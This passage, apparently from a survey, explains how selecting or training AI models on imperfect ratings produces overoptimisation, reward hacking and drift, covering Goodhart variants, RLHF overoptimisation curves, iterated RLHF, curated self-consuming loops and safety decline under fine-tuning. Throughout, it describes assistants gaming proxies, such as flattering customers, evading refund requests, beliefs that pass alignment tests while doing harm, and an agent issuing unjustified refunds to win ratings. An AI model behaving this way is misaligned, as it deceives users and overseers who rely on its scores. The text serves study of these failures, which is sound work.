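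Selecting by rating improves the assistant at first. After the easy gains in competence have been made, new variants differ less in how well they solve problems. When the variance of competence falls to 1, the correlation between rating and value is zero. At a variance of 0.5 the correlation is −0.33, and every further round lowers the assistant's value, even though each round's scatter plot is still a neat oval. Flattery has been rising since the first round, but the gains in competence were initially large enough to outweigh its harm.

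### What makes value fall

Within a single round, the expected value of a variant with score $s$ is $\rho s$ in the normal case, so if $\rho$ is positive, a higher score always means a higher expected value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that this still holds when the score's error is correlated with the goal, as long as the goal varies more than the error. They call the result benign because the goal keeps rising without limit as the score rises, even though the correlation between score and goal among the top scorers goes to zero.

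Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark in 1975, about statistical regularities that collapse when governments use them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which it happens:

- **Regressional.** Selecting on an imperfect score also selects for its error. The shortfall of $(1-\rho)\,m(n)$ is an example, and no inexact score escapes it.
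- **Extremal.** Selection reaches unusual cases where the old relationship between score and value no longer holds. Friendlier replies may please customers and help them, up to a point, after which the friendliness crowds out the answer.
- **Causal.** Acting on the score breaks the link that made it informative. Customers who got help often say thank you, but if the engineers train the assistant to fish for thanks, the number of thank-yous says little about how many people it helped.
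- **Adversarial.** An agent with different goals manipulates the score or the conditions under which someone measures it.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the regressional effect the easiest to beat: "just use Bayes!" In the normal case, that means multiplying each score by $\rho$ to estimate value. This makes the forecast accurate but doesn't change the ranking, so the shop would still pick the same evasive assistant. Extremal effects are harder to anticipate because the relationship between score and value changes sharply in a region where nobody has data.

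An exploit can do a lot of damage while it is still too rare to noticeably lower the correlation between score and value. Suppose one variant in a thousand has an exploit that gives it a score of +5 and a value of −3, and the rest follow the normal model with $\rho = 0.6$. Across all variants, the correlation is still about 0.58. The expected value of the highest-scoring variant is 0.88 with ten variants and 1.08 with a hundred. With a thousand, there is a 63% chance that at least one has the exploit, and the expected value drops to −1.18. If a variant with the exploit is selected in a repeated loop, the next round starts from a model that already has it.

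A smoother version appears in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026), which studies choosing among a model's answers by reward. Suppose the rewards of correct and wrong answers are both normally distributed, but the wrong answers have a mean that is lower by $g$ and a standard deviation that is larger by $h$. Accuracy then improves at first as $n$ grows and eventually gets worse. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

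$$n^\star = e^{g^2/(2h^2)}.$$

With standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, the crossover is near $n = 7$ for a one-point lead in the mean and near 3,000 for a two-point lead. Small differences in reward quality can therefore determine whether a team ever sees the decline.

### Heavy-tailed error and catastrophic Goodhart

The shape of the error distribution matters most for the highest scores. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, very extreme values are vanishingly rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns, they are rare but not negligible, and a very large sum usually comes from one very large term. If the score is $U = V + X$, where the value $V$ is light-tailed and the error $X$ is heavy-tailed, an extremely high score is almost certainly the result of a very large error.

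In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the error is independent of value and has a sufficiently heavier tail than value does, then as the score cutoff for selection rises, the average value of the selected candidates falls back to that of the unselected population. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. If the error is instead independent and sufficiently light-tailed, and value has no upper limit, the expected value of the selected candidates grows without bound.

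They also prove that a KL penalty, which developers use to keep a model close to its starting point, can fail to help. Suppose a model gives answers with a very large reward of about $t$ in a fraction $c/t$ of cases. This adds about $c$ to its average reward. If rewards are heavy-tailed, the original model already gives such answers often enough that the KL divergence between the two models shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows. The new model can then have an arbitrarily high average reward while barely differing from the original in KL divergence and being no more useful.

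Selection can have worse effects than returning the goal to its starting point. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, score and goal become *negatively* correlated among the top scorers. As a rough limit for such cases, they suggest that keeping a smaller share than $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$ can be counter-productive. A correlation of $\rho = 0.9$ would then justify keeping only about the top half, and 0.99 the top 14%. At 0.6 the formula gives more than 100%, so by this rule any selection could be counter-productive. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which heavy-tailed errors tend to be larger when the goal is low, and selection drives the goal to its minimum.

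Kwa and colleagues tested whether real scores are heavy-tailed by examining two open reward models, using up to 30,000 random sequences of text fragments and 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. They also searched for inputs with extreme rewards, but found no reward large enough to make the catastrophic strategy work.

Light-tailed errors aren't enough to guarantee safety either, because the errors must also be independent of value. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which value is normally distributed and the score is exact except for mediocre candidates, those with values between −1 and 1, whose errors have a standard deviation of 2. The score is unbiased at every level of value. Yet the highest scores come overwhelmingly from mediocre candidates with large positive errors, so the expected value of the top scorers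 tends to zero, the population average, as selection becomes stricter. Judges who can't tell a plausible answer from a correct one could produce errors of roughly this sort.

### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

The best-known measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human judgements were too expensive for the number of tests the team wanted, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of the true preferences and called its scores the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on these comparisons. They then optimised language models against the proxies and measured how the gold reward changed.

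They used two methods, reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one. In both cases, the proxy score kept rising while the gold reward rose and later fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

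The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ for each method. For best-of-$n$, the gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 10 for 60,000 answers. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

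Larger proxies and more comparison data led to higher gold rewards. Making the language model larger hardly changed the amount of overoptimisation. A KL penalty worked much like stopping early, though this may depend on the training settings. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much two methods have optimised.

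If the error were independent and normal, the gold reward would never have started to fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall, the $\beta$ term, to extremal effects, in which optimisation produced answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. Kwa and colleagues, who found light tails in open reward models, think the most likely explanation is that error and value are not independent. The two accounts are compatible. For example, if a proxy rewards length as if it were quality, its biggest errors will be on the longest and most tedious answers.

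Gao and colleagues also estimate the effect of training a new reward model on fresh judgements several times during the process. With $k$ stages, the final gold reward would be higher by $\beta d \log k$, but the regressional part of the loss would remain. They assume, but did not test, that the constants stay the same at every stage.

Later work has found the same rise and fall elsewhere. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reproduced it with open models, including when a quarter of the preference labels were flipped to imitate disagreement between human judges. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that it also appears when developers train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. But the true reward doesn't always fall. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model on a proxy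 reward for surface features of its answers. The proxy rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) makes a more general argument. Its main theorem implies that a sufficiently capable system that maximises a proxy will cause a catastrophe, unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true objective. A system with sufficiently constrained capabilities can still improve on the status quo if its proxy is suitable. That agrees with the shape of the 2022 curves, but the theorem doesn't give the location of the peak.

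### A simulation of models selected by alignment tests

Gao and colleagues' curves all describe optimisation from one starting model. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates selection over generations. Each simulated model is a set of "beliefs". Every belief has a true value $v$, which is how good or bad it is for the world, and an alignment signal $a$, which is how good it looks on a test. Test questions activate some of a model's beliefs, and the model's score is the average signal of those beliefs. Models with higher scores are more likely to be copied into the next generation. In some versions, mutation replaces a few of the copied beliefs with others from a common pool.

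Eicher counts a belief as deceptive if it looks good and does harm, so that $a > 0$ and $v < 0$. When $v$ and $a$ are jointly normal with means of zero, the share of deceptive beliefs before any selection is

$$R = \frac14 - \frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}.$$

The formula comes from rescaling the oval cloud into a round one, which turns the deceptive quarter of the plot into a wedge with an angle of $\pi/2 - \arcsin\rho$ out of a full $2\pi$. The share of beliefs that are deceptive is 25% with no correlation, 15% at $\rho = 0.6$, 10% at $\rho = 0.8$, and zero only with a perfect test.

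In the basic simulation, with 50 runs per setting, the correlation mattered much more than the strength of selection. The final share of deceptive beliefs fell from about 35% with an uninformative test to zero with a perfect one, but stayed between 19% and 21% across the whole range of selection strengths. Without mutation, the simulation could only reshuffle the initial beliefs, and much of the outcome depended on chance.

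Eicher then drew the beliefs from three clusters: benign beliefs that look good and are good, neutral ones near zero on both scales, and deceptive ones that look as good as the benign ones but do harm. The deceptive cluster made up 10% of beliefs at the start, and about 32% of beliefs were deceptive at the end. The 10% includes only beliefs from the deceptive cluster, whereas the 32% includes every belief with a positive signal and a negative value, including many from the neutral cluster. If each cluster had a standard deviation of 0.3, with no correlation inside it, and the other two clusters shared the remaining 90% equally, about 23% of beliefs would meet the second definition before selection began, so the true increase could be much smaller than threefold.

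The last set of simulations changed the tests over time. Rewriting questions to target common deceptive beliefs did not help by itself, and average true value fell by 0.06. Steadily raising the correlation between signal and value cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but test scores fell too. Combining both changes with mutation worked best. The deceptive share fell by 8.7 points, true value rose by 0.12, and test scores hardly changed. Eicher did not test the changes in pairs, so it isn't clear whether all three are necessary.

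Each of these beliefs has a fixed value, acts independently and adds to the total, whereas a habit in a real language model can help in one conversation and do harm in another. Mutation swaps beliefs at random, while fine-tuning shifts many behaviours together in directions that depend on the training data. The simulated models can't recognise a test and behave differently during it. The simulator also assigns every belief its true value, which a real developer can't look up. Under these assumptions, Eicher's results support the claim that better tests matter more than stricter selection, but a developer can't use them to predict how fast a real lineage will drift.

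## Repeated training on preferences and on chosen outputs

Gao and colleagues obtained their overoptimisation curves by training against a fixed reward model. An obvious remedy is to train a new reward model each round on fresh judgements of the language model's latest answers. They estimated its effect but did not test it.

### Iterated preference training

Researchers call this procedure iterated RLHF, where RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. As *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes it, a round goes roughly like this:

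1. Train a reward model on the comparisons collected so far.
2. Use reinforcement learning to raise the scores of the language model's answers, usually with a KL penalty.
3. Have the updated language model write pairs of answers to a new batch of prompts.
4. Have judges pick the better answer in each pair, and add their choices to the comparisons for the next round.

Suppose the first reward model overrates long answers. Reinforcement learning then produces very long ones. The judges often prefer the shorter of two answers, so the second reward model learns not to reward length. This correction only works if the judges notice the exploit and dislike it.

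### Four rounds in a controlled experiment

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) is the first systematic study of overoptimisation across several rounds of RLHF. It used a language model with 410 million weights and reward models with 70 million, or 160 million in some runs. A gold reward model with 7 billion weights replaced the human judges.

In each round, the gold reward model compared pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. The team trained a new reward model and then ran 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning against it. Every 300 steps, they measured the gold reward on 2,000 instructions kept out of training. They ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for every set-up except one, which had four.

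A developer who repeats the loop has to decide what to carry over from earlier rounds. Wolf and colleagues varied three such decisions:

| Decision | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons train the reward model | The newest only; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; all of them pooled | Pooling worked best |
| Which reward model to train against | The newest; the average or the lowest of all the models' scores; one model with averaged weights | Little difference at 70 million weights; at 160 million, the average and the lowest score came close to pooling |
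| Which language model to start from | The original; the previous round's; a blend | The original was the most robust |

Overoptimisation shrank from round to round. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence from the original model passed about 200. By the fourth round, the gold reward stayed positive even at high KL divergence with all three ways of combining the comparisons, as long as training restarted from the original model. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained in every set-up after the fourth round.

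In every round, the proxy and gold rewards diverged again once the language model had moved far enough from the answers in the latest comparisons. They diverged fastest in the first round. Renewing the reward model delayed the exploitation, for longer in later rounds, but four rounds didn't end it.

Pooling probably worked best because it gave the reward model more data. By the fourth round, the pooled set was four times as large as a single round's. When the team sampled from every round but kept the total size fixed, the result was only slightly better than with the newest comparisons alone. This suggests that the amount of data mattered more than which rounds it came from.

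### Why the starting model matters

Among the study's runs that sampled comparisons in the same way, those that restarted from the original model improved every round. Those that continued from the previous round's model overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth.

The KL penalty is part of the explanation. It measures the distance from the model that a round starts with, so it always pulls back towards the original model if every round starts there. If a round starts from the last round's result instead, the penalty doesn't count the distance already covered, and the total can keep growing even though the change in each round looks small.

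Long optimisation also makes a model's answers less varied. Reinforcement learning needs some attempts to score better than others, so a model that gives nearly the same answer every time has little to learn from, even if the new reward model is much better. Unlike a restarted model, it also has to unlearn the exploits it learned earlier.

The blended option starts each round from a model partway between the previous round's starting model and its final one. It improved steadily, and more with the larger reward models, but it didn't match restarting and couldn't recover the runs that had overoptimised badly. Wolf and colleagues think it might match restarting if given more rounds.

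A change counts as specification drift only if it persists through the weights or the training data, and restarting stops it from persisting through the weights. The shop would have to train every month's variants from January's assistant instead of last month's winner. It would then also lose anything useful the winners had learned, unless the training data could teach it again. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that restarting is robust but limits how far a model can improve.

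### How far the results carry

The experiment's language model has 410 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. Gao and colleagues provide some support for using a small model, since they found that the language model's size hardly changed overoptimisation, but they tested only a single round. The results for combining reward models differed even between 70 and 160 million weights. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the mechanisms, such as the accumulating distance from the original model, than for how many rounds a large model would need.

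There is also no general guarantee that the rounds converge. In the theory of performative prediction, which studies predictions that change what they predict, a reward model is stable if retraining it after the language model has optimised against it produces the same reward model. Repeated retraining is guaranteed to reach a stable reward model under certain conditions, one of which is that small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the language model's answers. Wolf and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning generally violates this condition.

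The simulated judge is a bigger limitation than the model size. The same gold reward model labelled the comparisons and scored the final answers, so the judge's preferences could not differ from the developer's goals in this experiment. Renewing the reward model can make it match the judge more closely, but the shop's customers would still dislike refusals.

### When retraining fails to correct an error

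Judges can also reward a flaw without liking it. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a model with 7 billion weights so that its better answers also tended to contain a particular word. A comparison records which answer won but not why, so the reward model learned to favour the word as well as quality. They then ran five rounds of RLHF with pooled comparisons, restarting from the initial model each time. The word spread rapidly in the first three rounds, more slowly in the fourth, and much less in the fifth.

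The correction came late because, once nearly every answer contained the word, both answers in a new pair usually had it, and the judge's choice gave no information about it. These pairs only slowly diluted the earlier, misleading ones. Quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round. Hahm and colleagues planted the link between the word and quality themselves, and they leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training.

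Retraining may even reinforce an error if the reward model is too simple to represent what people value. Such a reward model can correctly score the language model's current answers and still be wrong about which changes would improve them. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, trace the problem to standard reinforcement learning, which raises the current score but omits a term for how the resulting answers will change the next reward model.

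They propose adding a correction to the reward. In its simplest form, for an answer $y$ with reward $r(y)$ and true value $U(y)$, the correction is proportional to

$$-\big(r(y) - U(y)\big)\,\lVert \nabla r(y) \rVert^2.$$

The last factor measures how strongly retraining on that answer would move its score. The correction lowers the reward for answers that the reward model overrates, especially if retraining would soon expose the mistake. A developer doesn't know $U$, so a practical version uses the change in an answer's score between the last two reward models. If the score fell, the older reward model probably overrated the answer.

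In a simulation with a known true value, standard training approached the optimum and then moved away from it, while corrected training reached it. This failure was most likely when the reward model was too small, and making the reward model larger could substantially improve standard training.

Gauthier and colleagues also trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model for 500 rounds and compared its answers to 817 questions with those of a standard model. The version that used the simulated judge's own preferences in its correction won 440 comparisons and lost 256. The practical version won 242, lost 201 and tied the rest. The practical version's small advantage doesn't show that the standard model got worse over the rounds.

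### Training on the outputs that people pick

Some loops select training data through users' choices, without a reward model. The image generator Midjourney shows four pictures for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. The JourneyDB dataset collects the enlarged pictures, so anyone who trains a new model on it is training on what earlier users liked.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse this loop mathematically. Let $p_t(x)$ be the share of output $x$ among everything the model produces in round $t$. A user sees $K$ outputs and picks one, choosing $x$ with a probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where $r$ measures how much users like it. If the next model reproduces the picks perfectly, then

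$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,H_t(x), \qquad H_t(x) = K\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K-1} e^{\,r(x_j) - r(x)}}\right],$$

where the average is over the $K-1$ other outputs on display. $H_t(x)$ is the factor by which the share of $x$ grows or shrinks in one round.

Suppose there are only two possible answers, A and B, users see two at a time, and they pick A in 60% of the cases where they see one of each. If A starts with a 50% share, a quarter of the pairs are both A, a quarter are both B, and half are mixed. A's new share is therefore $0.25 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 55\%$. In general, a share of $p$ becomes

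$$p' = p^2 + 2p(1-p) \times 0.6 = p + 0.2\,p(1-p).$$

A's share rises to about 60% in the next round and 89% by the tenth. B eventually disappears, although users prefer it in 40% of direct comparisons. Showing users more answers at once speeds this up. A would reach 57.5% in the first round with four answers on display, and 60% with a very large number.

The gain in each round is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is the variance of a trait that is present in a share $p$ of the outputs. This is the covariance term of Price's equation, with no transmission bias because the next model copies the picks exactly. Ferbach and colleagues prove a similar result for any number of possible outputs:

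$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}\big[e^{r}\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[e^{r}\big] + \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Var}_t\big[e^{r}\big]}{e^{r_*}},$$

where $r_*$ is the highest reward that the original model's outputs can reach. As long as users like some outputs more than others, the expected reward rises. It keeps rising towards the maximum, and the variance falls to zero. The final model produces only the outputs that users like best among those the original model could already produce.

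When displays are very large, $t$ rounds of training on picks give the same distribution as a single run of RLHF from the original model with a KL penalty of strength $1/t$. The equivalent penalty is half as strong after two rounds as after one, and a tenth as strong after ten, even though nobody has trained a reward model or chosen to weaken the penalty.

If users pick what the developer wants, all this is an improvement, apart from the lost variety. At the shop, it would be specification drift. Suppose the assistant starts by evading 5% of late refund requests. The shop trains each month's assistant on the replies that customers pick from pairs, and when only one reply in a pair is evasive, customers pick it 60% of the time. The early figures would look reassuring, because evasion rises by less than one percentage point in the first month, but after eleven months it has reached 29% and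 is rising by about four points a month.

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as aeroplanes and cats. In each of ten rounds, an image generator made 50,000 pictures, a simulated user picked 2,500, and the team retrained the generator on the picks. When the simulated user preferred aeroplanes, the generator ended up making almost nothing else. In a second test, the reward was how confidently a classifier could name the object in the picture, whatever it was. The classes' shares of the generated pictures still became steadily more unequal, because some classes were easier for the classifier to recognise. This second test is the closer match to proxy optimisation, because nobody had expressed a preference between the classes.

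### Users who disagree or change their minds

The basic theory assumes that all users have the same fixed tastes. Zhao, Fu and Pham prove in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) that the expected reward still rises when users can differ from one another and choose inconsistently.

Tastes can also change in response to what the model produces. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, represent users' tastes as a list of numbers $w_t$, one for each feature that they might like. After each round, tastes move a little towards the average features $\bar\varphi$ of the new model's outputs:

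$$w_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,w_t + \beta\,\bar{\varphi}(p_{t+1}).$$

When a model generates many aeroplanes, users come to like aeroplanes slightly more and pick more of them, so the next model generates even more. If the model trains only on picks, it can end up producing any single output exclusively, with users' tastes matching that output exactly. An output takes over if it starts with a large enough advantage. In tests on CIFAR-10 with simulated users who initially liked aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When the users initially liked cats, cats took over.

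These tests don't isolate the effect of changing tastes. Fixed tastes would also have led to a takeover, as the experiment by Ferbach and colleagues shows. Wei and colleagues did vary the rate of adaptation $\beta$, but this mainly changed how fast the tastes moved. The tests also used a formula in place of real users.

If real users adapt in this way, fresh judgements become a weaker safeguard. The shop's customers might get so used to vague replies that they no longer mind them. A new reward model or satisfaction survey would then give the assistant high scores. The engineers could detect the change only by comparing the assistant's replies with the original refund policy.

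### Models that train on each other's outputs

Published model outputs can end up in the training data of several models. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026), two models each train on a mixture of real data, their own outputs and the other model's outputs, some of which users have picked. A larger share of picked data improves an isolated model's fit to users' preferences, but it can worsen that fit when two models train on each other's outputs.

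One experiment used two image generators, one whose users liked warm colours and one whose users liked cool ones. Each model trained on 8,000 images per round, half of them real and half picked from the models' outputs. The team then added 2,000 picked images for the warm model, which raised the picked share of its training data to 60%. When no more than 30% of the warm model's synthetic images came from the cool model, the extra images made its output warmer. When a larger share did, they made its output less warm, because they included more of the cool model's images.

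Zhang and colleagues also describe a subtler reversal, in which the picks push a model in the right direction but the other model's reaction more than cancels the push. Their worked example is not very convincing, because its models interact too strongly to settle at the balance point it analyses. Each exchange between them multiplies part of any deviation from that point by about −1.6, so repeated training would swing further and further away.

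One test used two small language models, one that summarised long articles and one that paraphrased short texts. Each trained only on data from the other's task. Each model's performance on its own task hardly changed, but it improved by its own measure on the other's inputs. A developer who tested each model only on its intended task would have missed most of the change.

### When reference data stops the runaway

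Restarting from the original model helps because it ties every round to something from before the loop began. Reference data does this through the training set. It is a fixed collection of examples from outside the loop, such as human-written answers or saved outputs of the original model. If picks make up a share $\eta$ of each round's training data and reference data makes up the rest, the update becomes

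$$p_{t+1}(x) = \eta\,H_t(x)\,p_t(x) + (1-\eta)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x).$$

Keeping a fixed share of reference data in the training data prevents any one answer from taking over completely. If half the training data is reference data, an answer that makes up 10% of the reference data can't fall below 5% of the model's output. Bad habits in the reference data persist for the same reason, so its contents matter.

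A limit on growth needs more reference data. The factor $H_t(x)$ can never exceed $K$, because the most an output can do is win every display in which it appears. If picks make up less than $1/K$ of the training data, the reference data always outweighs this growth, and no output can exceed its reference share by more than a factor of

$$\frac{1-\eta}{1-K\eta}.$$

Ferbach and colleagues prove the equivalent result for KL divergence. If each choice is between two outputs and the chosen outputs make up 25% of the training data, no output can grow to more than 1.5 times its reference share. If each choice is among four outputs, the chosen outputs can make up at most 10% of the data for the same limit to hold.

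Many loops remain stable well beyond that point, because real preferences are rarely so one-sided. Suppose the shop mixes customers' picks with old transcripts in which 5% of the replies to late refund requests are evasive, and customers again pick the evasive reply in 60% of mixed pairs. The update rule then gives these long-run rates of evasion:

| Reference data in each round | Evasion settles at |
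|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1% | 95% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 15% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 90% | 5% |

The drop is steep between 10% and 20% because, within that range, the reference data starts to dilute evasion faster than picking spreads it. While evasion is rare, picking multiplies it by about 1.2 each month, so this happens once picks make up less than $1/1.2$ of the data, or about 83%. Stronger preferences or larger displays raise the growth factor, so the shop would then need more reference data.

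Outcomes are harder to guarantee when users' tastes change. Wei and colleagues prove that, with enough reference data, the model and its users always reach the same final state, wherever they start. Their condition is extremely conservative, however. Even if users are almost indifferent between outputs, their picks must make up less than a sixth of the data. At the strength of preference used in the paper's own experiments, the limit would be about one pick in ten billion training examples. Yet in those experiments, a mix of 10% picks and 90% reference data kept all ten classes close to equal, whether users initially preferred aeroplanes or cats. Ferbach and colleagues, whose simulated users had fixed tastes, kept the classes roughly equal with one-third picks.

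Zhang and colleagues prove that a system of two connected models settles in a single state if both use enough real data. Real data may not be enough if some users choose outputs dishonestly, for example to sabotage a competitor's model. Wei and Zhang (2025) report in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* that the expected reward still rises if the saboteurs' preferences correlate positively with those of ordinary users, but that adding real data doesn't guarantee an improvement if the correlation is negative.

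The choice of reference examples can matter as much as the amount. Wei and colleagues simulated users who liked aeroplanes, and wanted four of the ten CIFAR-10 classes to each keep at least 8% of the output. When reference data spread evenly over all ten classes made up half of each round, the four classes had only 5.9% to 7.7% each. A collection concentrated on the classes at risk kept all four above 8% after 20 rounds, although it made up only a third of the data. This collection cost about 7% more because the team had assigned higher prices to examples of the rarer classes.

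## What happens to behaviour the metric ignores or penalises

A selection metric covers only part of the specification. Behaviour outside that part can erode if it has no effect on the score, because nothing maintains it. If it lowers the score, selection removes it.

The shop forbids its assistant to give one customer another customer's address. Customers rarely ask for one, so a variant that has lost this rule gets the same ratings as one that still follows it. Keeping addresses private is therefore a neglected behaviour. Refusing late refunds plainly is an opposed behaviour, because customers give it low ratings.

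In Price's equation, a behaviour the metric ignores has a covariance with selection of about zero, so any change comes from retraining itself and can go either way. A behaviour the metric penalises has a negative covariance in every round where the variants still differ in that behaviour. The engineers can tell the two cases apart using the lineage whose winners are chosen at random. If the assistant gives out addresses just as often in that lineage, the ratings aren't the cause. Honest refusals, which the ratings penalise, should last longer in that lineage than under the ratings.

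An easier check is to restore the lost behaviour and score the model again. The score will fall if the metric penalises the behaviour and stay the same if the metric only ignores it.

### Self-training without a safety score

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tracked how a model answered harmful requests over a long training run in which the reward did not depend on those answers. They used Absolute-Zero, in which one model invents coding problems and then solves them. A Python interpreter checks the work, and the model earns rewards for setting problems it can learn from and for solving them correctly.

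The team trained two models with 7 billion weights for 200 steps. Every ten steps, they sent each model the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test, and counted the safe answers. The share of safe answers trended downwards throughout. They also tested finished Absolute-Zero models of two sizes, and all of them gave fewer safe answers than the models they started from. The models' maths improved a lot over the same training, with one 7-billion-weight model going from 54.0% to 72.6% on a set of competition problems.

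Some of these models started out pretrained but without separate safety training, so they may have had little safe behaviour to lose. But the decline also appeared in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had received safety training before it practised on planning tasks it created itself. In another test, an agent that operates a computer taught itself to use new software, and its success rate in one code editor rose from 13.0% to 40.5%. After this training, it also followed harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked phishing links it had previously avoided.

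Shao and colleagues then looked for the cause. The problems and solutions the model had written for itself were ordinary coding material with no harmful content. To separate the effect of the data from that of the training method, they trained the original model on the correct solutions from a run, using supervised fine-tuning. That model gave safe answers to 52.25% of the requests, compared with 63.5% for the model trained by reinforcement learning. The difference is 45 answers out of 400, which is too large to be explained by the choice of requests.

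Shao and colleagues conclude that optimisation pressure may be a primary cause, though they call the ablation preliminary. The comparison shows that harmless data can do different amounts of damage depending on the method. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because supervised training may just have moved the model further from its starting point.

Similar declines have been reported without retraining. In one case, a customer-service agent began issuing unjustified refunds after its stored memories linked refunds to high ratings.

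### Fine-tuning on ordinary tasks

Neglected behaviour doesn't always get worse. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* provides the broadest evidence, because it measured 15 kinds of behaviour in four models before and after training on maths or programming. This gives 60 combinations of model and behaviour:

| | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning on checkable answers |
|---|---|---|
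| Average size of the change | 4.96 points | 1.53 points |
| Clearly changed | 18 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| Same to within 5 points | 32 of 60 | 47 of 60 |
| Unclear | 10 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

Under supervised fine-tuning, 28 of the 60 measures moved in the desired direction, 30 moved in the undesired direction and two did not change. Behaviour that the metric merely ignores therefore seems more likely to drift in either direction than to get consistently worse. Safety may seem to decline so often partly because earlier training has already raised it to a high level, which leaves more room to fall than to rise.

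Other factors probably explain part of the gap between the two methods. The supervised runs took more than twice as many steps, at two to four times the learning rate, and only the reinforcement learning runs included a KL penalty. Each combination of model, method and task also had only one training run. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) argues that estimating a fine-tuned model's safety reliably requires several runs of both training and testing.

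Adapting a model to medicine can make it safer or less safe. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a Llama model with 3 billion parameters fine-tuned on 8,000 patient-doctor consultations. Its score on medical exam questions held steady, but the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. Among the medical models in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), UltraMedical was consistently safer than the general model it came from, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs.

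In *SafeTune*, adjusting a clinical assistant's weights layer by layer brought its refusals of harmful requests back towards their original level and left its medical accuracy essentially unchanged. The medical metric had therefore ignored these refusals rather than penalised them.

A behaviour the metric ignores can also stay unchanged. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked models 550 questions on contested topics such as immigration and abortion at many training checkpoints, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Supervised fine-tuning set the models' stances early, and the choice of dataset determined which stances they took. A Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, became 38 percentage points more likely to give a neutral answer about immigration, with most of that shift in the first tenth of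 training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset of instructions, was neutral about as often as before and became 15 points more likely to give a supportive answer.

WildChat and Alpaca are meant to teach models to follow instructions, not to instil views on immigration. But 72.3% of the WildChat examples about immigration were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive, so the models also learned those stances.

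The preference training that followed changed the stances much less. In the two popular datasets the team used, the preferred and rejected answers mostly took the same stance and differed in style, so training on them put little pressure on stance in either direction. The team describes the drift as "minimal to no", which is a bit strong, since one algorithm raised support on climate change by 27 points. Still, the result suggests that a behaviour can persist without being rewarded if the training doesn't systematically favour a change.

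### Why training reaches the weights that matter for safety

A model has billions of weights, and its safety seems to depend on a small fraction of them. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which removing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety behaviour, while removing a random 3% had a negligible effect. This makes it puzzling that training on maths problems damages safety at all.

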